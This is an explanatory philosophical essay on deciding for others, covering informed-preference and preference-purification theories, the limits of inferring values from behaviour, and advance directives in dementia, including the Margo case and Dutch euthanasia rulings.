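Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that basing well-being on fully informed preferences is unworkable. The adviser must know what each possible life would be like to live, but some experiences depend on not having had others. In Sobel's example, someone who has experienced many possible first kisses can't experience the next one as a person who had never kissed anybody would. Similarly, Tomas can't know what it is like to grow old in one house without ever leaving it if he also remembers five years in a care home.

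Even if the adviser lived each life in turn and forgot it before starting the next, he would eventually have to remember them all to compare them, and then he would have a past that belongs to none of them. Descriptions would avoid this difficulty, but they are a poor substitute for experience, which is why parents tell children to try a food before refusing it.

Railton suggests building up to full information through small changes, since we often know how someone's wishes would change if they learned one more fact. This works only if the order of learning doesn't affect the final result, which he calls "a big 'if'". A man who first hears about a care home from a contented resident may interpret everything he learns later more favorably than one who first hears about a death there.

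The objection is more serious for a definition of well-being than for Ana, who has to compare only three arrangements, not every life her father could lead. In 2009, Sobel himself still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible, although he accepted that they faced serious objections.

### Would Tomas recognise the adviser's authority?

The philosopher Connie Rosati objects that even a perfectly informed adviser might have no authority over the person being advised. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her work, Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and full information could break that connection by changing who is judging.

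Suppose Tomas loves his card games partly because he believes that his friends come for his company. The adviser knows that one comes for the whisky and another because his wife sends him. Knowing this, the adviser loses his own taste for the games and advises Tomas to give them up. He may have discovered that the games were never worth much, or the knowledge may only have made him more cynical. If it has only made him more cynical, Tomas has no obvious reason to take his advice about friendship.

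Rosati also argues that the theory identifies a person with their current motives, even though people can have ideals that conflict with those motives. Tomas has a short temper and wishes he were patient. An adviser with the same temper and more information might only tell him how to win his arguments. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are among a person's motives, so the adviser would have them too. This seems right about Tomas's wish to be patient, but it doesn't resolve the card game example, where information changed what the adviser cared about.

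Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, raises a related difficulty. An adviser can't reasonably want someone to have a desire that would be irrational for them, and whether it would be irrational depends on how they could come to have it. So what the adviser could reliably convey to the person limits what he can reasonably want for them. On a bad evening, when Tomas can follow very little, his adviser could reasonably want very little for him, even though as much is good for him then as in the morning.

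### Settling for less than full information

In his 2025 defence of informed-preference theories, Fumagalli rejects the fully idealised version, with its all-knowing adviser, as untenable. He defends a version that requires only accurate information about the options, careful judgment about them and reasonably consistent preferences. These requirements come in degrees, and how much information is enough can vary with the person and the choice. To have an informed preference about the home near Ana, Tomas might need to know about the rooms, the food, the fees and his old friend. He would still be recognisably himself after learning all that, so Sobel's and Rosati's objections have much less force against this version.

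The difficulty is that somebody has to decide when Tomas knows enough. Suppose he likes the home after visiting it, changes his mind when he hears how many of the staff left last year, and likes it again when he learns that they left because of a manager who has since been sacked. Ana could get either answer by choosing when to stop adding information. She can't settle the matter by including everything there is to know, either. Fumagalli cites Sarch's point that the account becomes unilluminating if full information includes the true theory of welfare. Telling Ana to do what Tomas would want if he knew what was good for him would then help her no more than telling her to do what is good for him.

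Fumagalli thinks deciders can often narrow the possibilities by using several kinds of evidence. Researchers can ask factual questions to find out whether people understand their options, or track their eye movements to see whether they looked at every option. Experiments also show that many people revise inconsistent choices once they notice the inconsistency. Ana can easily use the first method by asking Tomas what he thinks the home is like before she asks whether he would live there.

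### The cafeteria

Economists correct for error through preference purification, which reconstructs what a person would choose without errors of reasoning and uses that as the standard of their welfare. Sunstein and Thaler use it because the customers in their cafeteria example take whatever is at the front, so the director can't just defer to their choices.

Infante and colleagues report that Sunstein and Thaler's stated aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves", so they don't want the director simply to impose her own views. Since customers' choices at the counter don't reveal that judgment, Sunstein and Thaler look to the choices customers would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

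If this works, the director is in a different position from a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child really wants the chocolate and will enjoy it, so the wish is not a mistake. The customer is supposed to be more like someone who buys the more expensive of two identical electricity supplies because the tariffs are confusing. Infante and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to call this a mistake, since nobody wants to pay more for the same electricity, but they see no equally obvious ranking of cake and fruit.

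The economists Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker apply purification to medicine. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments. The answers conflict with expected utility theory, which values a gamble by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. The economists would use the answers to estimate how much the patient exaggerates losses and distorts probabilities, correct for both, and choose the treatment based on the corrected preferences.

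Suppose an operation has an even chance of adding four good years to a patient's life or taking away three, and the patient weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. By the patient's stated preferences, the operation is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 × 3 = −1, so the doctor shouldn't operate. Without the extra weight on losses, it is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so the doctor should operate. Removing that weight is right if it is an error, like misreading a dosage. But it may be part of how much the patient values the years they already expect, and the calculation doesn't show which it is.

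### The cake at the front of the counter

Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes each of us has an inner rational agent, who has consistent preferences but is trapped in a psychological shell that distorts them. They test this assumption by imagining Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much good the fruit would do him and how much pleasure the cake would give him. But this knowledge may not settle how much health is worth how much pleasure. If it doesn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front.

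Correcting all of Joe's errors might therefore leave him without a preference between cake and fruit. If a rational person must rank everything, SuperReasoner would have to choose a ranking arbitrarily, and it would be odd to say that Joe had held that ranking all along.

Consistency has a similar limit as a guide. In a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, the first choice is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the certain money in the first case and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. Let u be the value of $500,000 and v the value of $2.5 million, and let the value of receiving nothing be 0. The first choice implies that u > 0.10v + 0.89u, so 0.11u > 0.10v. The second implies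 the opposite, that 0.10v > 0.11u. Expected utility theory therefore requires such a person to change one of the choices, but doesn't determine which.

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) agrees that economists can't assume a complete set of hidden preferences. If the purified preferences are meant to be real states of mind, it is psychologically unrealistic to claim that everyone has them. If they are only what the person would prefer in better circumstances, they may have little to do with what that person cares about now.

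Thoma's solution is to start from people's desires about the features of options, rather than their preferences between the options. Joe may not have a ranking of snacks when he reaches the counter, but he already wants to be healthy, to eat something nice and not to spend much. He forms a preference by combining these desires, and he can make mistakes when he does. Thoma gives the example of a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who avoids mince pies because she doesn't know that they contain no meat. A decider can disregard that choice without assuming an inner rational agent, because the choice fails by the vegetarian's own standards.

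When Joe has made no clear mistake, Thoma would treat each of his choices as an acceptable way of combining his desires. She therefore defends Bernheim and Rangel's cautious rule, which leaves indeterminate which option is better for him. This may be because Joe's desires are too vague to settle the matter, or because there is too little evidence about whether he has made a mistake. Either way, the director has no basis for saying that Joe would really prefer the fruit.

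This conclusion is right about Joe, and it also suits Ana. She can usually find out what Tomas wants from a home, such as quiet, company and not being a burden, even when he has no settled view of any particular home. But Thoma concedes that her approach allows a decider to overrule people's choice of means to their own ends. She asks why someone who defers to people when they are wrong about what is good for them shouldn't also defer when they are wrong about how to get it. Fumagalli objects that the underlying desires can be vague too, and that reasoning can properly change them. Tomas may start out wanting not to be a burden and, after talking to Ana, decide that this was never a sensible thing to want. Fumagalli also denies that informed-preference theories need an inner rational agent, since they set conditions on preferences and not on the psychological process that produces them.

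### The same behaviour and opposite wants

A decider who corrects errors has to separate what a person wants from how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong prove that observing behaviour isn't enough to do this. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it, and the planner, which contains all of the person's rationality and biases, turns those wants into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and has to infer p and R from it.

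Suppose Tomas takes his heart tablet on mornings when the pill box is open on the table and misses it on other mornings. Each account in this table predicts this pattern.

| What he wants | How he chooses | What would help him |
|---|---|---|
| A tablet every day | Thinks he has taken it unless he sees the box | Leaving the box open on the table |
| A tablet only when the box is on the table | Always does what he most wants | Leaving things as they are |
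| The opposite of whatever he does | Always does what he least wants | Making him do the opposite |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine | Nothing |
| To miss the tablet every day | As a forgetful man with the opposite wish would | Hiding the box |

The last row is one case of a general construction. For any planner p, let −p be the opposite planner, which treats every want as its reverse, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so a person with the opposite wants and the opposite planner behaves exactly as the original person does in every situation. Asking Tomas what he wants doesn't settle which wants he has, because speaking is also behaviour. A man who always did what he least wanted could say "I want my tablets" because saying it was what he least wanted to do.

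Preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists normally do, would not rule out the account on which Tomas wants to do exactly what he does and always does what he wants. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an object's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest description of everything Tomas would do in any situation takes 10,000 bits. Any combination of wants and planner that fits his behaviour must take nearly that many, because adding a short instruction to run the planner on the wants turns the combination into a description of his behaviour. The account on which he always does what he wants needs only the 10,000-bit description and a short instruction, so it is always among the simplest. The accounts on which he wants nothing, or always does what he least wants, are among the simplest for the same reason.

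Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the sensible account in the first row is more complex than these, because it has to specify what Tomas forgets, when and how often. They haven't proved this, and the conjecture also depends on using a reasonable programming language, which nobody has fully defined. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't separate the sensible account from its opposite in the last row, because reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a short instruction.

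More observation doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. This is harmless for prediction because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains, two theories that always make the same predictions are equally good for predicting, and no data will ever favour one over the other. But it matters a great deal to someone acting on the person's behalf, as the last column of the table shows. Mindermann and Armstrong adapt an earlier theorem to show that, without assumptions about the person's rationality, any plan the decider follows could fall short of the best plan by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

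Ana has no real doubt about the tablets. She assumes that people don't generally aim at the opposite of what they want, that forgetting is a failure, and that if Tomas swears when he finds his pill box full at bedtime, he meant to take the tablet. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't come from observation alone. They infer that people share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's wants and mistakes. But in a 1974 study they cite, people disagreed about which answers to Allais's gambles were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued with them.

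So however long an AI system watches a person, it can't learn what they want unless its designers also build in some view of how people make mistakes. A relative already has such a view, but Ana's may differ from her father's. If he thinks worrying about money is prudent and she thinks it is an anxious habit, they will disagree about which of his choices are mistakes.

### Extrapolated volition

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. He meant, roughly, what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. In his simplest example, someone asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond,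 but the diamond is in box B. He wants the diamond, so handing him box B would serve him better.

This goes well beyond supplying information. The phrase about being more the people they wished they were gives weight to the kind of ideal that Rosati said a fully informed adviser would neglect, such as Tomas's wish to be patient. But it also moves the judge further from the actual person, which strengthens her worry about authority. Growing up further together could change people in almost any direction.

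Yudkowsky anticipated some of this by describing three ways an extrapolation can be troublesome. It has high spread if small differences in the process lead to very different wishes, as when Tomas's view of care homes depends on which one he sees first. It is muddled if the person's wishes contradict one another. It has a large distance if the result would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. The distance is small in the case of box B, because one can open the lid and show the man the diamond. It would be enormous if Ana concluded that her father, after several decades of further reflection, would want to give up cards.

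### Goodhart's law without true values

The usual account of Goodhart's law compares a proxy, U, with what the person truly values, V. Charlie Steiner, who works on how AI systems could learn human values, argues that no such V exists inside people. An observer who tries to infer a person's values has to choose what counts as part of the person, what to do when they say different things at different times, and how to extend their wishes to new situations. Different choices give different values, and none is uniquely correct. If the usual account is taken literally, every possible AI fails, since no U can match a V that doesn't exist. Steiner wants a relative version of the law that compares the AI's values with several reasonable models of the person and still explains the bad behaviour.

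In the earlier example, Ana could choose any amounts of time at home, x, and company, y, for which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. Suppose one reasonable reading of what Tomas says and does gives time at home twice the weight of company, so that his good is 2x + y, while another gives x + 2y. If Ana goes entirely by the first reading, she chooses x ≈ 3.74 and y ≈ 2.74, which scores 10.21 on that reading, the maximum, but only 9.21 on the second. If she provides the two equally, with x and y both about 3.32, she scores about 9.97 on both readings. Going entirely by one reading therefore gains about 0.25 on that reading and loses about 0.75 on the other. Ana can see that this is a poor exchange without knowing which reading is true, or whether either is.

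Dropping the idea of true values doesn't make Ana's task easier, though. Arguments that proxies fail usually rest on the generous assumption that there is a definite right answer. Without one, Ana still has to avoid the same mistakes, and she also has to decide which interpretations of her father are reasonable enough to count.

### Is a corrected preference a better target?

Correcting a preference can remove one error and introduce another. In the earlier calculation, Ana chose the care arrangement that looked best out of 100 using Tomas's reports, whose errors had a variance of 1, and the expected true value of her choice was 1.77. Suppose that correcting his false beliefs reduces the variance of his errors to 0.25, but her guesses about what he would then want add independent errors. If her errors have a variance of 0.25, the expected true value rises to 2.05. If they have a variance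 of 2, it falls to 1.39, and she would have done better to use his original reports.

Ana can't easily tell how large her errors are. If she misreports what her father says, he can contradict her, but the better-informed Tomas is hypothetical and can't. If she is tired and would like him to move, she can, without being dishonest, keep adding facts that he would surely consider if he understood them, until the corrected Tomas agrees with her. A relative who tries several reconstructions and acts on the most convincing one is selecting among noisy estimates, and her own wishes may have helped to make it convincing. Predicting what a patient would actually say is hard even though the prediction can be compared with the patient's answer.

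Ana's correction of Tomas's preference is much easier to justify if he then states the corrected preference himself. If she takes him to see the home and he says he would like to live there, his informed preference has become a stated one, and he can still take it back. A small correction of fact is also easier to justify than a large change of outlook, because the person can usually confirm the fact as soon as he hears it. For example, if Ana hides the car keys because her father doesn't know that the road is flooded, she can show him the water.

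Some corrections have to remain guesses, because the facts are too complicated for Tomas or there is no time to explain them. Ana can still test her guesses when he is able to answer. Before he visits each care home, she could write down what she expects him to think of it. If she is wrong about three homes out of four, she has little reason to trust her guess about a fifth that he is too ill to visit.

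## When an earlier wish conflicts with present interests

Ana could avoid much of this guessing if Tomas wrote an advance directive on one of his good mornings. Suppose he writes that if he ever stops recognising his daughter, he wants no hospital treatment and no antibiotics. Four years later he takes Ana for a kind neighbour, but he feeds the birds, sings along with the radio and is delighted by every visitor. Then he catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. The usual order of priority for surrogates puts a directive first, so it seems Ana should let him die.

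According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, advance directives suit the conditions for which the law first developed them, such as a persistent vegetative state. A patient who has permanently lost consciousness has no new interests that could conflict with an earlier wish, but someone with dementia may have many.

### Margo

*Advance Directives*, a paper on dementia and surrogate decisions, opens with the case most philosophers use. As a medical student, Andrew Firlik regularly visited a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo, and he wrote about her in 1991. She told him she was reading mysteries, but her place in the book jumped around from day to day. In her art class she painted nearly the same picture each time. She loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he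 had ever known.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin added an imaginary detail in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Suppose that years earlier, when Margo was fully competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she might get after developing Alzheimer's. Now she has such an illness. Dworkin's argument for following the document runs roughly as follows:

1. People have critical interests as well as experiential ones, and critical interests matter more to how well a life goes.
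2. A person's critical interests survive dementia, even if the person no longer understands them.
3. The competent Margo had the authority to judge what her critical interests required, and the present Margo does not.
4. So her carers should follow the earlier refusal.

Experiential interests, such as Margo's interest in her sandwiches, are interests in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests are interests in the things a person judges to be important for a good life. A parent has a critical interest in a child's success, for example, regardless of how hearing about it would feel. Graham (2020) explains in *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* that Dworkin thought people also want their lives to be coherent and to end in a way that fits their character. A woman who has always prized her intellect may think that ten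 years of rereading the same page would spoil her life as a whole.

For Dworkin, Margo loses her authority only if she loses her general autonomy, the ability to act from her own character and convictions, and not just the ability to make a complicated medical decision. Once her general autonomy has gone, her carers can respect only her "precedent autonomy", the decisions she made while she still had it. They would follow the document because the decision was hers to make, not because it is evidence of what is good for her now, just as doctors respect a competent patient's foolish refusal.

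Dworkin also thought that following the refusal would be best for Margo, since her critical interests outweigh her experiential ones. If he was right, substituted judgment and the best-interests standard agree, and Margo's autonomy doesn't conflict with her good. He allowed that people might have other reasons to treat her, because they might find it unforgivable to let someone die who so plainly enjoys her life. But he insisted that treating her would violate her autonomy.

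### Interests she no longer understands

The law professor Rebecca Dresser objected in 1986 that a surrogate's decision can affect only the present and the future. It may be sad that Margo's earlier interests went unfulfilled, but nobody can change that now. Antibiotics can still give her more mornings in the art class.

This is a good argument about experiential interests. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Dworkin's position, there is no point in giving a grown woman the dolls she wanted as a child if she would no longer enjoy them. But critical interests can outlast the experience of caring about them. If a sailor loved a wooden boat, it makes sense to look after the boat for the sailor's sake even after their death. Margo's interest in not ending her life with dementia may be like that.

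Whether the sailor's case is convincing depends on what well-being is. A hedonist would say that preserving the boat does the dead sailor no good, and that Margo's refusal matters now only through its effects on how people feel. A desire theorist who counts only preferences that last until they are satisfied would also dismiss the case, but one who gives priority to lifelong wishes could agree with Dworkin. So Ana can't accept the premise that critical interests survive dementia without taking a side in a dispute that philosophers haven't settled.

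*Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* also challenges the argument from autonomy, holding that respect for a person's autonomy requires honouring only the person's current desires. This fits the case of the boy who wanted to ride a roller coaster at fifty, since nobody would force the man he became to ride it. Dworkin can reply that the man reconsidered and changed his mind, whereas Margo lost the ability to have an opinion on the subject, so no later decision of hers has replaced the earlier one.

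A surgeon should respect a refusal that a patient signed that morning, even though the patient is now under anaesthetic and isn't thinking about it. This seems to support Dworkin, but the unconscious patient still has the desire, just as a sleeping pianist still knows how to play, while Margo may no longer have hers in any sense.

In a 1995 reply to Dworkin, Dresser also doubted that most people care so much about the shape of their lives, since many take life a day at a time and adjust to whatever comes. A defender of Dworkin can answer that his argument applies only to people with strong convictions about this, and that signing a refusal is some evidence of having them. The evidence is weaker if the person signed a standard form because a solicitor suggested it.

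### Is Margo still the same person?

Derek Parfit argued that a person's survival over time consists in psychological continuity, or overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits. Severe dementia breaks many of these links. Dresser used this idea to suggest that the woman who signed the document and the woman eating the sandwich may be different people, in which case the first has no more right than a stranger to refuse treatment for the second.

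If dementia literally made Margo a different person, her savings would belong to the earlier Margo's heirs, and a husband who still visited her would be a widower. People who dread having dementia themselves would be mistaken, because someone else would have it. Hardly anyone accepts these consequences. The philosopher David DeGrazia points out that Margo could still exist even if she has lost the capacities that make someone a person. She may always have been something more basic, such as a conscious mind, that can be a person for part of its life.

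A change of identity would not necessarily defeat Dworkin's conclusion either. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in 1990 that if the successor is no longer a person, the earlier self has something like a property right over her, similar to people's right to decide what happens to their own corpses. But a corpse has no interests, while Margo's successor enjoys her lunch, so the comparison seems weakest on the point Buchanan and Brock need it to support.

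In 2002, Jeff McMahan developed a version of the objection in which Margo remains the same individual. He argued that people's special concern for their own past and future should weaken as their psychological connections to them weaken. The earlier Margo's interests would then carry over only weakly to the present Margo. DeGrazia replied that the earlier self can strengthen this concern by seeing the later stage as a real part of her life story. According to the encyclopedia, this reply is odd because it would make the rational degree of concern for one's own future partly a matter of choice.

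McMahan nonetheless sided with the earlier self when the patient is no longer a person, because the earlier self was rational and autonomous and her interests belong to a much longer part of the life. He also assumed that a severely demented patient has no strong interest in staying alive. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, disagrees. She argues that a few years of senility can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, while the present patient's survival is at stake. Her argument is persuasive for someone like Margo, who has a good deal to lose, but it is a much weaker reason to prolong the life of a patient who is frightened most of the day.

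### Who has authority over her?

In her best-known objection, from 1999, Jaworska disputes the premise that the present patient has no authority. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to have values with the ability to act on them in a complicated world. Dementia can destroy the second ability long before the first. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still be devoted to her family or believe in helping other people, but have too poor a short-term memory to carry out the simplest plan. Jaworska argues that the patient's values are enough to give her present interests authority, and that the surrogate's job is to help her act on those values.

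Suppose Tomas, while competent, refused treatment because he valued his independence above everything. With dementia he no longer cares about independence, but he worries all afternoon about whether his friends will have enough to eat when they come for cards. He can't shop or remember what day they are coming. On Dworkin's view, Ana should still follow his old commitment to independence, while on Jaworska's she should order sandwiches for his friends and have his pneumonia treated.

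Jaworska distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. Roughly, people who value something would regard ceasing to care about it as a loss or a mistake, whereas someone who merely wants a biscuit would not mind if the craving passed. Firlik's description of Margo doesn't show whether she still valued anything in this sense, so Jaworska's objection may not apply to her. It does apply to many people with milder dementia, and anyone deciding for them should look for present values before concluding that only their earlier ones count.

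Seana Shiffrin would set a lower bar for autonomy. On her view, much of the point of autonomy is to control one's own experience by making choices, and even someone with no lasting values can do that by pushing a spoon away. A defender of Dworkin can accept that such choices deserve some protection and still hold that autonomy matters far more when it involves values. That seems right when the choice is between life and death, but it is less convincing when the question is whether to hold a struggling patient down.

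Dresser's objection about foresight applies even to a patient who has lost all her values. Someone who signs a refusal of treatment and then finds life in a wheelchair better than expected can revoke the refusal. Margo can't, so strictly following directives denies her a freedom that competent people have. Competent patients also get an explanation from a doctor before refusing treatment, whereas people can sign directives without any advice and with only a vague idea of what dementia is like.

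But Margo, while still competent, might have visited a dementia ward, seen that some of the patients were perfectly happy, and refused treatment because the thought of being happy in that way appalled her. In that case, her present contentment is no reason to think she was mistaken. *Advance Directives* proposes that surrogates stop weighing autonomy against beneficence and ask only which wishes are authentic, in the sense of not being alien to the person. A surrogate who did this would still have to judge whether contentment would have seemed alien to Margo.

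### Writing instructions for an imagined future

Tomas wrote in his directive that he should not be given antibiotics once he no longer recognised his daughter. The only dementia he had seen was his mother's, and in her last year she neither knew him nor had a good day. He therefore used recognition as a proxy for a life worth living. The proxy fitted everything he had seen but could fail in other cases, just as Ana's rule that a warmer house is better worked well up to 20 degrees but would have been dangerous at 29. Tomas could complain if the house got too hot, but he is no longer able to correct the directive.

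Suppose Tomas thought that if he stopped recognising Ana, he would have a 90% chance of being miserable and a 10% chance of being content. Let the extra life from antibiotics be worth −20 if he is miserable and +10 if he is content, and let death now be worth 0. The expected value of treatment is then 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 10 = −17, so it made sense to refuse it. But by the time he has pneumonia, Ana can see that he is content, so treatment is worth +10. Even by his own estimate, he would have done better to refuse antibiotics unless he seemed content. That instruction is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, while refusing them in every case is worth 0.

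Suppose Tomas also has a critical interest, worth 15, in not ending his life as a man who doesn't know his daughter. Treatment is then worth 10 − 15 = −5 even if he is content, so he was right to refuse it unconditionally. Dworkin would subtract the 15, but Dresser would not. Ana needs to know whether her father's refusal was a prediction that he would be miserable, which she can now check, or a judgment about how his life should end, which his good mood doesn't contradict. A sentence explaining why he refused treatment would have helped her more than a precise condition for refusing it.

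A badly chosen condition for Tomas's refusal is an ordinary error, since it would mislead his daughter Ana even if nobody tried to influence whether it was met. A Goodhart effect can follow once people know that the refusal depends on whether he recognises her. If Ana dreads losing her father, she can rehearse her name with him every morning so that the refusal never takes effect. A nephew impatient to inherit can choose Tomas's worst evenings to quiz him and write down his answers. In either case, whether Tomas recognises Ana soon becomes a poor guide to how he is faring.

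Graham describes covert consciousness, a condition that few people consider when they write directives. Up to 15% of patients whom doctors carefully diagnose as awake but unaware turn out to be covertly conscious. In the most widely cited case, researchers asked such a patient to imagine playing tennis or walking around her home, and a brain scan showed the same activity as in healthy people following the same instructions. Someone who refused life support "in a vegetative state" may have assumed that they would not be conscious and so could not benefit from it. Graham argues that surrogates for covertly conscious patients should base their decisions on how the patient probably experiences the condition now.

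Many directives are less specific than the one Tomas wrote. Graham reports that only about 25–30% of people have a directive, and that many are inconsistent, too general to help with a real decision, or based on a poor understanding of the treatments. Vague wording avoids the problem of a badly chosen condition, but it leaves more to the decider, whose opinion may be worse than the old instruction. Updating a directive helps while the person is competent. Sim and Wrigley note that recent wishes carry more authority than old ones, other things being equal, because wishes can change.

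The US President's Council on Bioethics preferred documents that name a trusted person to ones that give instructions, arguing that people who can no longer govern themselves need loyal care more than self-determination. If Ana's father had named her to decide for him, she could take into account that he is happy now. But her tiredness and tastes could also influence her decisions, and he may have written the directive to guard against that.

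### The law in England and Wales

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires anyone who decides for an adult without capacity to act in that person's best interests. The official notes explain that the Act doesn't define the term because it covers such a wide range of decisions. Section 4, *Best interests*, instead lists what the decider must do:

- consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when;
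- encourage the person to take part in the decision as fully as possible;
- consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything relevant that they wrote while they had capacity;
- consider the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced their decision.

If the decision concerns life-sustaining treatment, the decider must also not be motivated by a desire to bring about the person's death.

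Section 4 therefore makes both the old wish and the new one relevant, and it doesn't rank them. If Tomas had written that he never wanted to live in a care home, and he now likes the one near Ana, she would have to consider his statement but could still let him stay. This suits a decider who can see the person and think about the particular case. It also means two conscientious deciders could reach opposite conclusions without either breaking the law.

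Refusals of treatment fall under other sections of the same Act and have much more force. A valid and applicable advance refusal binds doctors as if the patient had capacity and were refusing now. To cover life-sustaining treatment, it must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if the patient's life is at risk. A document like the one Dworkin imagined for Margo could meet these conditions, and her doctors could not then override it merely because treatment would be better for her.

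Two exceptions address some of Dresser's worries. The refusal doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds for believing that the patient didn't anticipate the present circumstances and would have decided differently if they had. It also doesn't apply if the patient has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. The Act says a patient needs capacity to withdraw a refusal, but its clause on inconsistent behaviour doesn't mention capacity, so what a patient does after losing capacity can arguably count. If Tomas never imagined that he could forget Ana and still be happy, his doctors may have grounds to treat him. But if he imagined it and refused anyway, his happiness and his love of the birds don't obviously allow them to override the refusal.

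### The Dutch coffee case

Dutch law allows people to request euthanasia in advance, as well as refuse treatment. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *decisionally incompetent patient without a clear advance directive* describes the case that tested this law. A woman with Alzheimer's disease had seen her mother go through dementia in an institution and did not want the same. In her first directive, she asked for euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still competent to some degree. In her second, written a year before her death, she asked for it "when I myself think the time is ripe".

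As her condition worsened, she often said she wanted to die, and often added shortly afterwards, "But not now." When her general practitioner explained euthanasia, she thought it was going too far. Seven weeks before her death, at the intake interview for a nursing home, her husband asked the home's doctor to act on the directive. The doctor watched and spoke with her at length. She was often distressed and told carers she wanted to die, but she also said several times that things weren't that bad yet. Two independent doctors agreed that the legal criteria were met.

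In April 2016 the doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her, because she would probably have refused it. When the doctor later began to inject the lethal drugs, the woman sat up. Her family held her while the doctor finished.

The review committee found against the doctor. The woman's wording suggested that she expected to make the request herself when the time came, and the committee thought that any doubt about an irreversible act called for caution. It also held that the doctor should have stopped when the woman sat up. A patient who can no longer form a view about euthanasia may still be able to object to a needle. Shiffrin's point about exercising one's will applies here even if Dworkin is right about who may decide whether the woman should die.

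Prosecutors, by contrast, considered the directive clear, according to the Public Prosecution Service's *Doctor in euthanasia case found guilty but no sanction imposed* (2019), but they argued that the doctor should have kept asking the patient whether she wanted to live, and held back as long as her answers left room for doubt. They asked for a conviction without punishment, but the court in The Hague ruled that the doctor had acted with due care. According to Buijsen's *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (2022), the court reasoned that requiring doctors to confirm the wish with an incompetent patient would make advance requests pointless.

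The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld that decision in April 2020 and set out when doctors may act on such a request. The patient must have asked specifically for euthanasia if advanced dementia left her unable to express her will. Doctors may interpret the written request in light of other evidence about her intentions. The patient must also be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement. Because a patient with dementia may behave unpredictably, the doctor may have reason to give a sedative beforehand. In a parallel ruling, the court set aside a disciplinary warning against the same doctor (Supreme Court of the Netherlands, *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia*, 2020).

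What the patient says after losing competence still matters, but in a limited way. Buijsen explains that doctors can't automatically treat a contrary remark as withdrawing the request. But the remark may show that her present state is not the one she had in mind when she wrote the document, and then they can't grant the request. The court thus used her present behaviour mainly as evidence of whether the old instruction fitted her situation, much as Ana could use her father's good mood to check his prediction that he would be miserable.

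The Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation* (2019) does not support letting a contented patient die for the sake of her critical interests. Under the ruling, doctors need both an earlier request and a present interest in dying, and even then they are never obliged to act. Dutch doctors therefore could not have ended Margo's life, however clearly she had asked for it, because she wasn't suffering. Dworkin's argument would require only the request. It would have more force in England, where Margo could refuse antibiotics in advance and would not have to be suffering for the refusal to take effect.

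Buijsen argues that the Supreme Court's reasoning was badly incomplete, because it relied on parliamentary papers from about twenty years earlier and never mentioned the rights to life and to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It is also unclear why the woman changed her directive to say that she would choose the moment herself. Sedating a patient in secret may spare her distress, but it also suppresses the last evidence she could give that the directive no longer suits her.

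Cases like this are rare. Buijsen counts 947 reported cases of euthanasia involving dementia from 2012 to 2019, of which 14 relied on a written directive. In 2025 there were 499 cases, 11 involving patients who were no longer competent, according to NL Times' *10,341 euthanasia deaths last year* (2026). Nearly everyone with dementia who chooses euthanasia in the Netherlands asks for it while still able to. This spares their doctors and families the conflict between an old wish and a new one. But some of these patients may be giving up months or years they would have enjoyed.

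## How well relatives and predictive models know what a patient would want

Most people never write a directive. Suppose Tomas hadn't written one either, and a stroke has left him unconscious. His doctors ask Ana whether he would want a ventilator. Under substituted judgment, she should give the answer he would give if he could.

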